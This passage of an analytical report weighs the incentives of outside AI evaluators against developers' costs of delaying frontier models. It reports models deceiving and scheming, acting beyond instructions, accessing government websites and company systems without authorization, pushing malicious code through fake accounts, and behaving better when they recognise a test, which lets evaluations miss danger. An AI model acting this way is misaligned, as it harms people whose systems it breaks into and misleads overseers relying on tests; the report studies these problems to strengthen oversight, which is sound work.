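In the last example, an evaluator with a $60 million franchise had an expected loss of at most $6 million, even for a proven lie. Other people can lose far more from a finding. A developer loses sales if the finding makes it hold back a leading model, and the public is harmed if the finding wrongly clears a dangerous one. Developers don't publish what a delay costs them, but Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has made a rough estimate possible.

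### What a month's delay costs in sales

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September 30, or about $5.7 billion a month.

Most of that money would still come in if Anthropic delayed its next model, because customers would keep using the current ones. The cost of a month's delay is therefore monthly revenue, times the share the new model would earn, times the fraction of that share Anthropic would lose for good rather than collect later or earn from an older model.

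*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. That figure is an upper limit for any single model, since Anthropic had several recent ones on sale. A range of 30 to 80 percent seems reasonable for one model's share.

The part lost for good is harder to estimate. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, and less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A subscriber usually keeps paying through a short delay, but if a programmer who pays by the token uses a rival's model in October, Anthropic won't recover that revenue in November.

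Other facts make the loss smaller. Anthropic can't sell more than its computers can handle, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes computing capacity as a possible bottleneck at current growth rates. New models can also reduce revenue, because they often come with lower prices. Nolan reports that such price cuts and contract discounts together reduced Anthropic's growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The table assumes that Anthropic permanently loses between 5 and 30 percent.

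| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monthly revenue | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Share the new model would earn | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Part of that share lost for good | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Cost of a month's delay | $85 million | $430 million | $1.4 billion |

Even the low figure is about twice the high estimate of METR's whole franchise value.

OpenAI's revenue is less certain. In July 2026, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at about $100 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, which leaves $32 billion to $54 billion for OpenAI, or $2.7 billion to $4.5 billion a month. Under the same assumptions as for Anthropic, a month's delay would cost OpenAI between $40 million and $1.1 billion.

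Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter offers a rough check on the middle estimate. Its revenue grew by 47 percent, after growing by 144 percent in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period in which Anthropic's models were less impressive than OpenAI's, though he notes that some people also blame the season. At the earlier growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would have been $28.3 billion, $11.3 billion more than it was. No company can grow that fast for long, so most of the gap probably has other causes. But if weaker models explain even a tenth of it, they cost Anthropic about $380 million a month in revenue, which is close to the middle estimate.

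These are losses of revenue, not profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15 percent, so $430 million of sales would normally yield about $65 million in profit. During a short delay, though, the company would still have to pay for most of the computers it had reserved, so the lost profit could be much closer to the lost revenue.

### Company value and competitive position

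A delay could cost a developer's shareholders more than the lost sales. Fiegerman (2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic in June. One percent of that is nearly $10 billion, more than 20 times the middle estimate for a month's delay. Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets cut their valuation of Anthropic by about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue, or about $39 billion at the June valuation. Investors react this strongly because they use one quarter's results to predict all the later ones. A delay might reduce a company's value by billions if investors took it as a sign that the company was falling behind, but it might have no effect if they saw it as a brief precaution.

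Developers lose more from a delay when they have competitors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in June but warned that the lead "could be fleeting". OpenAI has said that its own pause in training hurt its competitive position, and argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will host embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

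Like Apollo Research, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states, so the law doesn't require it to put sales first. Its directors can accept the cost of a delay, but their legal duty doesn't specify how large a cost to accept.

A delayed release also needn't slow a developer's research, because its staff can often use the model before customers do. The delay does much more damage if the problem makes the model unsafe to use inside the company too. OpenAI now runs an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

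### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back.

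OpenAI's own tests seem to have driven the decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes it to concerns that the company's researchers raised. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, also reports that internal testing found the problems. Neither account credits an outside evaluator.

Outside pressure may still have played a part, because it was a bad time to release a model that ignored its limits. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

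Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than the middle estimate. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had new products. Many would have switched to GPT-6.1 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI kept the revenue from those customers. But it did give up a model it expected to be much better at working without human help.

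OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, adding safety testing after it decided that the model's hacking ability might reach the "critical" level in its own safety rules, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level, meaning it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and limited its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Outsiders helped test those safeguards, but OpenAI itself made the assessment that slowed the release.

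Internal tests start earlier than outside ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes checks that begin during research and continue while staff use a model, long before customers get it. A problem that staff catch at that stage never becomes an outside finding, so these two cases don't tell us much about how OpenAI would have treated the same bad news from an outside evaluator.

### Has an outside evaluator ever delayed a release?

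The clear cases of outsiders restricting a release involve governments. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during this period. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, not to an evaluator's report. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that same week, but nothing public indicates that the evaluation prompted the request. The export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models that month also came from the government.

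Apollo Research came closer in 2025, when, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, it found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying the model, even inside the company. Anthropic had seen related problems in its own tests and released a later version in which it said it had largely fixed them. Apollo's advice may have made the fix more urgent, but there is no public sign that it changed the release date.

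There seems to be no documented case in which an outside evaluator's finding was the main reason for delaying or restricting a frontier model. Some cases may have stayed private, since a developer can fix a problem that an evaluator reports, delay its launch by a week and never mention either. The British and American institutes have found flaws that developers fixed before launch, and some of those fixes may have taken time the developers had planned to spend on other things.

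The expected cost of an adverse finding to a developer is therefore the cost of a delay multiplied by the chance that the finding causes one. Using the middle estimate, a finding with a 10 percent chance of delaying a model by a month has an expected cost to Anthropic of $43 million. At a 1 percent chance, the expected cost is $4.3 million. A developer has less reason to pressure an evaluator whose findings rarely change anything, but the public also gets less from that evaluator's work.

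### What METR's review changed

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research is the best-documented example of an adverse finding about a developer's safety case. In its February report, Anthropic based its claim of very low risk on a survey about how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6.

METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR objected to the argument itself too, because AI could speed up research enough to be dangerous well before it automated research completely.

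METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because newer evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question. METR faulted Anthropic's reasoning, not the model, so its finding gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

Anthropic responded by revising the report. METR published two versions of its review, the original and an update that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR also recommended surveying more people, offering more precise answers and reporting other evidence that could give earlier warning. There is no public sign that the review affected what Anthropic released or when.

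METR went on to review two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August, and published the reviews in October and November. A developer that expects a critic to examine its argument has a reason to prepare a better one, which could matter a great deal if the evidence about a later model is less reassuring. But correcting a report costs almost nothing compared with delaying a model, so we can't tell from METR's experience whether Anthropic would accept a finding that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

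### Catastrophe as the law defines it

The harm from a wrong finding has no market price, but recent state laws indicate what legislators consider catastrophic. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

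New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state later amended it to follow California's law closely, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also concerns catastrophic risk and will require outside audits.

| Law | Maximum fine |
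|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $1 million in less than eight minutes. The low estimate for a month's delay is 85 times California's maximum fine for a violation.

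California's SB 53 fines large developers that fail to publish a safety plan, break that plan, make false statements about catastrophic risk or fail to report a serious incident. A developer that met all these requirements could cause a catastrophe and owe no fine under the law, though its victims could still sue.

Lawsuits are a stronger deterrent, but only up to the amount a company can pay. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover a $1 billion disaster many times over but less than 2 percent of a $10 trillion one, and the victims would have to bear most of the rest.

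### Expected harm

Expected harm is a harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose an evaluator wrongly clears a model that is good at hacking, and releasing it creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyberattack that does $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million. If the evaluator had reported the danger, the developer could have spent a month on better safeguards and halved the chance, reducing the expected harm by $50 million. That is less than even the low estimate of what the month would cost Anthropic.

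If the chance of the attack were 1 in 100, the same month of work would prevent $500 million in expected harm, slightly more than the middle estimate. The extra month is worth its cost only in this second case, even though the model, the evaluator's mistake and the size of the attack are the same in both.

A month's delay breaks even when the expected harm it prevents equals the revenue Anthropic loses. The table shows how much the delay would have to reduce the probability of a disaster to break even, for disasters of different sizes.

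| Size of the disaster | Delay costs $85 million | Delay costs $430 million | Delay costs $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8.5 percentage points | 43 percentage points | Impossible |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 70 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 7,100 |

On these numbers, preventing a disaster that only just meets the legal threshold would rarely justify a month's delay. Counting the deaths adds little, because US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, which puts 50 deaths at $650 million. The economic case for delaying a leading model therefore rests mainly on disasters hundreds or thousands of times larger than the ones the law mentions. A $10 trillion disaster would cost somewhat less than the output the International Monetary Fund estimates the world lost to Covid-19.

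A developer's lost revenue is only a rough measure of how much a delay harms society. Revenue that goes to a rival's model instead is mostly not a loss to society. But a good model is worth more to many users than they pay for it, and they lose that extra value while they wait. Many people seem willing to accept some delay. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed.

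### Why the probabilities are disputed

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of millions of houses. They have no comparable record for AI, because no model has yet caused a disaster anywhere near $100 billion and the models change every few months. People have to estimate the chance of each step that would lead to a disaster instead, and small disagreements about the steps multiply. Suppose a disaster requires four things to happen. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance will put the overall risk at about 6 percent, while someone who gives each a 10 percent chance will put it at 1 in 10,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of five for each step and by a factor of 625 for the overall risk.

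The same evidence can also support opposite conclusions. When models broke into real companies during Irregular's tests, they did little lasting damage. An optimist can conclude that such failures stay small and that people catch them, while a pessimist can reply that the models got past safeguards nobody had checked and that more capable models will do more harm. A test result can't settle this disagreement because it measures what a model can do, not how many people will try to misuse it or how well their targets will defend themselves.

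It's also hard to know how much risk any one release adds. Delaying a model prevents little harm if attackers could get nearly the same help from another company's model. But if the model is well ahead of the others, a delay may give defenders time to fix their systems.

People disagree even about how large the harm would be in the worst outcomes. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thinks the filing considerably understates the danger. Nobody can put a convincing price on human extinction. Someone who counts all the people who might otherwise have lived will consider almost any delay worthwhile if it reduces the risk even slightly, while a person who distrusts tiny probabilities will want much better evidence before asking a company to give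 up $430 million.

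## Whether the possible loss outweighs the temptation

An evaluator that cares only about its income stays honest if p × L × V is at least G. The exposure probability, p, is the hardest of the four to estimate, because nobody can count the wrong findings that went unnoticed. It matters most when an evaluator reports that a model is safer than it is.

### How a wrong reassurance stays hidden

Much of the evidence behind a reassuring finding is secret, and the evaluator may have to take the developer's word for some of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, but it couldn't publish the answers. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees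 who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Outsiders can't tell whether other answers would also have changed if METR had been able to check them as closely.

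If METR's conclusion about Opus 4 was wrong, people had little time to find out before newer models replaced it. Evaluators treat an uneventful period of use as evidence. METR (2026) wrote in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator that reports before a release doesn't have that evidence.

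Reputation gives evaluators the least incentive to avoid the most harmful errors, because mistakes about rare disasters are especially likely to go unnoticed. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1 percent a year. If customers use the model for six months, there is a 99.5 percent chance that nothing happens and the finding looks correct. But if the evaluator overlooks that a model deletes files without permission once in every 10,000 tasks, users will probably notice within days.

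### Models that recognize tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can mislead even a careful evaluator. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, but not whether they act on that recognition.

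There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an exercise that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the exercise was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected its predecessor, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one exercise, but if the pattern is general, an evaluator whose test Fable 5.2 recognized might see only a fifth of the cheating it would otherwise do.

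Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they recognize a test. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic didn't estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

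A model that suspects a test may act more safely or less safely. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. But in one run it suspected a test, guessed that it was supposed to follow a hazardous instruction, and did so.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a finding can be wrong when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and an evaluator reports that the model is below a safety limit of 10 percent. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25 percent. The evaluator described the test results accurately but was wrong that the model was below the limit. Running the same tests more times wouldn't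 help, and a second evaluator with similar tests would probably confirm the mistake.

Even the organizations with the best access can't always tell whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test. Britain's AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

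Some measurements are too uncertain for anyone to prove them wrong. When METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. Sol made these attempts more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

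### What brings errors to light

The break-ins during Irregular's tests show how errors can surface and how long that can take. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic reported that the two affected organizations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Its first search missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR's independent review, it found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

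In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew that claim and concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

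Anthropic, not an outside evaluator, made these mistakes, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it didn't find the January break-in until seven months later, and it might never have looked without another company's disclosure and METR's planned review. An evaluator's mistake could easily stay hidden longer if the developer were less willing to search.

Companies can also hold back what they know. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected clients beyond the three already named (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its own case six weeks later. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Some of these may contradict earlier findings, but outsiders will find out only if the companies publish the details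 or someone leaks them.

Leaks are better at exposing bias than error. An employee who saw an evaluator soften a paragraph can tell a journalist, but may not know whether the original paragraph was correct.

### AVERI's double-blind pilot

Repeat tests catch errors better than waiting for accidents does, but they carry risks for both sides. The developer could use the evaluator's questions to prepare its next model if those questions pass through its systems, and the evaluator could leak the model if the developer hands it over.

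In August 2026, Google DeepMind and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, reported a pilot of a possible solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an evaluation in which AVERI couldn't see the weights of Google's model (the numbers that determine its behavior) and Google couldn't see AVERI's questions.

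The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read. Both sides approved the code, then sent in the encrypted weights and questions. The questions were unused ones from AILuminate, a safety test run by the consortium MLCommons. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

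The pilot still required some trust in Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and that Google's own services signed and verified the proof that the enclave was running what both sides had agreed on. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small enough to run on a single chip. The encryption slowed the computation by less than 5 percent. Most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review, and AVERI took no payment.

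If developers adopted this method for their leading models, p could rise, because evaluators could reuse secret questions and repeat one another's tests without revealing them. The pilot itself did little to raise p, because AVERI reported its results to Google in confidence and nobody published a score, so outsiders have nothing to check. Hiding the questions from Google also doesn't stop the model from recognizing that it is being tested.

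### False alarms and false reassurances

False alarms and false reassurances are discovered in different ways. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that test recognition doesn't undermine a claim that a model can do something. If an evaluator watched a model break into a well-defended network, the model has that ability whether or not it recognized the test. Other researchers can often check the claim by repeating the attack. A claim that a model seldom does something harmful is much more fragile, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognized the test.

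An evaluator may also warn that an ability makes a model too dangerous to release. Developers usually release the model anyway, and usually no disaster follows. Leicht expects opponents of regulation to use such cases against evaluators. He imagines them arguing that evaluators were also skeptical of OpenAI's o1 model, and that its release caused no harm.

An evaluator can expect to lose more from a correct warning than from a wrong reassurance. Suppose a developer releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. An evaluator that warned about the model has a 99 percent chance of looking alarmist, while one that called it safe has a 1 percent chance of looking negligent. If an evaluator loses 2 percent of its franchise value by looking alarmist and all of it by missing a disaster, the expected loss is about 2 percent for the warning and 1 percent for the reassurance. The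 warning would have the smaller expected loss if donors barely mind false alarms, which may be true of those who worry most about AI.

### A rough estimate of p

The table combines the ways a wrong reassurance could come to light, treating them as independent. For the finding to be discredited, people must also blame it rather than a later change to the model or its safeguards. All the inputs are guesses.

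| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident reveals the error | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| A leak or later disclosure reveals it | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| A repeat test reveals it | 2% | 10% | 15% |
| At least one of these happens | 4% | 20% | 35% |
| People then blame the finding | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Exposure probability, p | 1% | 10% | 25% |

The low case fits a claim that concerns a rare catastrophe and rests on secret evidence, while the high case fits a claim about common behavior that other researchers can test.

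### The expected loss

For METR and Irregular, the table below uses the earlier loss shares, L, of 5 percent for an honest mistake, 20 percent for doubts about neutrality and 100 percent for a proven lie. For Accenture, it uses 50, 70 and 100 percent, because Accenture's V includes only the business that a bad evaluation could affect. The low and high values of V are the earlier estimates, and the middle value is their geometric mean.

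| Evaluator | Low p × L × V | Middle p × L × V | High p × L × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 1% × 5% × $5 million = $2,500 | 10% × 20% × $14 million = $280,000 | 25% × 100% × $40 million = $10 million |
| Irregular | 1% × 5% × $1.7 million = $850 | 10% × 20% × $23 million = $460,000 | 25% × 100% × $300 million = $75 million |
| Accenture | 1% × 50% × $23 million = $115,000 | 10% × 70% × $146 million = $10 million | 25% × 100% × $933 million = $233 million |

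The assumptions in the high case are very favorable to the argument from reputation. An evaluator would lose everything only if people learned that it had lied, and a lie is harder to discover than an error. All three cases also leave out the chance that an honest finding is discredited.

The high estimate for METR is 4,000 times the low one. Uncertainty about p accounts for a factor of 25, L for a factor of 20, and V for a factor of 8. Better information about METR's finances would therefore narrow the range less than better information about how often wrong findings come to light and how people react to them.

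### The temptation

METR's main temptation is to protect its access. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a quarter of its franchise value (V) depends on access to one developer, but that an unwelcome finding has only a 10 percent chance of ending that access. If V is $14 million, shading the finding protects an expected $350,000, slightly more than the $280,000 METR would expect to lose by shading it.

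The result for Irregular is similar. If it has four equal customers and an unwelcome finding has a 10 percent chance of driving one away, G is $575,000 and the expected loss is $460,000.

Accenture's temptation comes mostly from its consulting. If work connected with Anthropic brings in 1 percent of its revenue, or $700 million a year, and a tenth of that is profit, Accenture earns $70 million a year from the relationship. With a 20 percent yearly risk of that profit ending for other reasons, the relationship is worth $233 million. A 10 percent chance of losing it puts the temptation, G, at $23 million, more than twice the expected loss of $10 million.

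In the middle case, the expected loss is smaller than the temptation for all three evaluators, though only narrowly for METR and Irregular. METR would have enough reason to be honest if p were 12.5 percent instead of 10, or if it had an 8 percent chance of losing access after an unwelcome finding. Changing V wouldn't help METR or Irregular, because it affects the expected loss and the temptation equally. Since developers have kept working with METR after its critical reviews, 8 percent may be realistic for ordinary criticism, but it could be much too low for a finding that delayed a major release.

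### What a developer could afford to pay

A developer could in principle offer an evaluator any amount up to the expected cost of an adverse finding. For Anthropic, the middle estimate of that cost was $4.3 million if the finding has a 1 percent chance of delaying a model by a month, and $43 million if the chance is 10 percent. The table uses the values of p × L for METR and Irregular to show how large V would have to be for an evaluator to resist.

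| Temptation, G | V needed if p × L is 25% (high) | V needed if p × L is 2% (middle) | V needed if p × L is 0.05% (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350,000 (METR's access) | $1.4 million | $17.5 million | $700 million |
| $4.3 million | $17 million | $215 million | $8.6 billion |
| $43 million | $172 million | $2.15 billion | $86 billion |

In the middle case, METR wouldn't have enough reputation at stake to outweigh the $4.3 million offer, even if V were $40 million, its high estimate. Irregular would have enough only if V were near its high estimate of $300 million. Accenture's middle p × L is 7 percent, so it would need a V of $61 million to outweigh the smaller offer and $614 million to outweigh the larger one. Its middle estimate of V is $146 million, which is enough for only the smaller offer.

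### Public harm and the incentive to be careful

An evaluator also has to decide how much testing to do. In the first section's example, another $500,000 of testing cut the chance of missing a dangerous ability by five percentage points. If people treated a miss as an honest mistake, its expected cost to METR would be 10% × 5% × $14 million, or $70,000, using the middle estimates of p and V. The extra testing would therefore save METR only $3,500.

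For the public, the same testing could be worth more than it costs. In the earlier cyberattack example, if the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, a warning that the developer acted on would prevent $500 million in expected harm. Even if the developer acted on only one warning in ten, the extra testing would be worth $2.5 million to the public. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, the benefit would be $250,000, which wouldn't cover the cost of the testing unless developers acted on more warnings.

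For METR to do this testing out of financial self-interest, a miss would have to cost it an expected $10 million. With the same p and L, that would require its franchise to be worth $2 billion.

### Nobody is offering a bribe

There is no public evidence that a developer has ever offered an evaluator money for a better finding, so the figures of $4.3 million and $43 million may seem irrelevant. Critics of the current system reply that developers don't need bribes, because they can influence evaluators through access, scope and wording.

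METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is an example of limited scope. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days. MINT Research reports that METR and OpenAI had agreed on a scope that excluded how the agents' behavior arose during training. On the day METR published its report, OpenAI disclosed that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. In August, the public therefore had only OpenAI's account of the cause. Six days may have been too short to investigate training as well, and OpenAI has since agreed to let METR assess a training run.

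OpenAI had more direct control over the wording of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, since METR (2026) noted at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Company review doesn't necessarily change a report. Anthropic reviewed METR's 2025 report before publication and made no modifications, and METR says the review didn't affect its conclusions or tone. But evaluators who know that a company's lawyers will read a draft may write more cautiously from the start, perhaps without noticing.

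The honesty condition offers almost no protection against this kind of pressure. A report that skips a question or uses a milder adjective may contain nothing false, so nobody can discredit it. If p is close to zero, so is the expected loss, however valuable the evaluator's reputation is.

### Staff who care about the mission

The honesty condition leaves out evaluators' commitment to their mission. We can include it by adding a term, M, for the value they place on honesty itself. The condition becomes

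p × L × V + M ≥ G

Unlike the expected loss, M doesn't depend on anyone discovering the truth. In METR's middle case, M needs to be only $70,000 to close the gap between $280,000 and $350,000. A single METR researcher may be giving up several times that amount each year by not working for a developer. This is a good reason to doubt that METR would knowingly publish a false finding, and it suggests that METR's motives protect the public more than its financial stake does.

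The answer is weaker for a company whose managers also have to satisfy investors or sell consulting. It also doesn't address scope, because people who believe their presence makes a developer safer may accept a narrow assignment to stay. And good motives don't help an evaluator detect a model that behaves well only in tests.

### Several evaluators would have to be wrong

If three evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of missing a danger and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something fools all three at once, such as a model that can detect tests. If each evaluator's overall chance of a miss is still 20 percent, the chance that all three miss the danger rises to about 10 percent.

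Evaluators share causes of error. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that break-ins at four developers, which had looked like separate failures, all came from one issue at one supplier. Reviewers can also depend on the same evidence. Anthropic reports that its internal review team and METR both endorsed its 2025 assessment of sabotage risk, though they doubted some of the arguments. Both relied heavily on information Anthropic had supplied.

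A second evaluator may be more useful for exposing the first one's mistakes. If Irregular knew that AISI would repeat its tests using different methods, p would be much higher than 10 percent. But outside evaluators tend to specialize, so they seldom repeat each other's work.

### The developer could lose too

A developer that pressured an evaluator would be risking its own reputation, which is worth far more than the evaluator's. Suppose Anthropic had a 10 percent chance of being caught, and the scandal would reduce its $965 billion valuation by 1 percent. The expected loss would be nearly $1 billion, more than twice the middle estimate of the cost of a month's delay. On these numbers, Anthropic could expect to lose more than it gained by offering a bribe, even if the evaluator would take it.

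The same fear of being discredited does less to stop evaluators from accepting a narrow scope or giving developers a right to approve the text. Developers can write these terms into an ordinary contract and defend them as protection for trade secrets. After Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what evaluators publish, both companies still signed agreements with well-known evaluators.

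Fear of a scandal also can't restrain a developer that doesn't know its model is dangerous. Anthropic's own audits missed how recklessly Claude Mythos 5 could behave, so if an outside evaluator had made the same mistake before the release, Anthropic would have had no reason to question it.

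## How licensing, required audits and pooled fees would change the sums

On the middle estimates, METR and Irregular each stand to gain slightly more by shading a finding than they stand to lose. Laws and funding rules could change that by raising the value of trusted work (V), the share of it that a discredited finding destroys (L) or the chance that people recognize a wrong finding (p), or by reducing what an evaluator gains by pleasing a developer (G). Illinois and California passed laws of this kind in 2026, members of Congress have proposed others, and researchers have suggested new ways to pay evaluators.

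| Rule | Intended effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Required audits | Higher V, from steady demand | Higher G, if developers choose their auditors |
| Licenses that a public body can revoke | Higher L | A new temptation to please that body |
| Limits on income from one client | Lower G | Fewer specialists can qualify |
| Pooled fees | Lower G | Lower L, if assignments ignore past quality |
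| Inspections of evaluators' work | Higher p | Extra cost and delay |

### Illinois's required audits

Illinois's SB 315 covers developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent rule.

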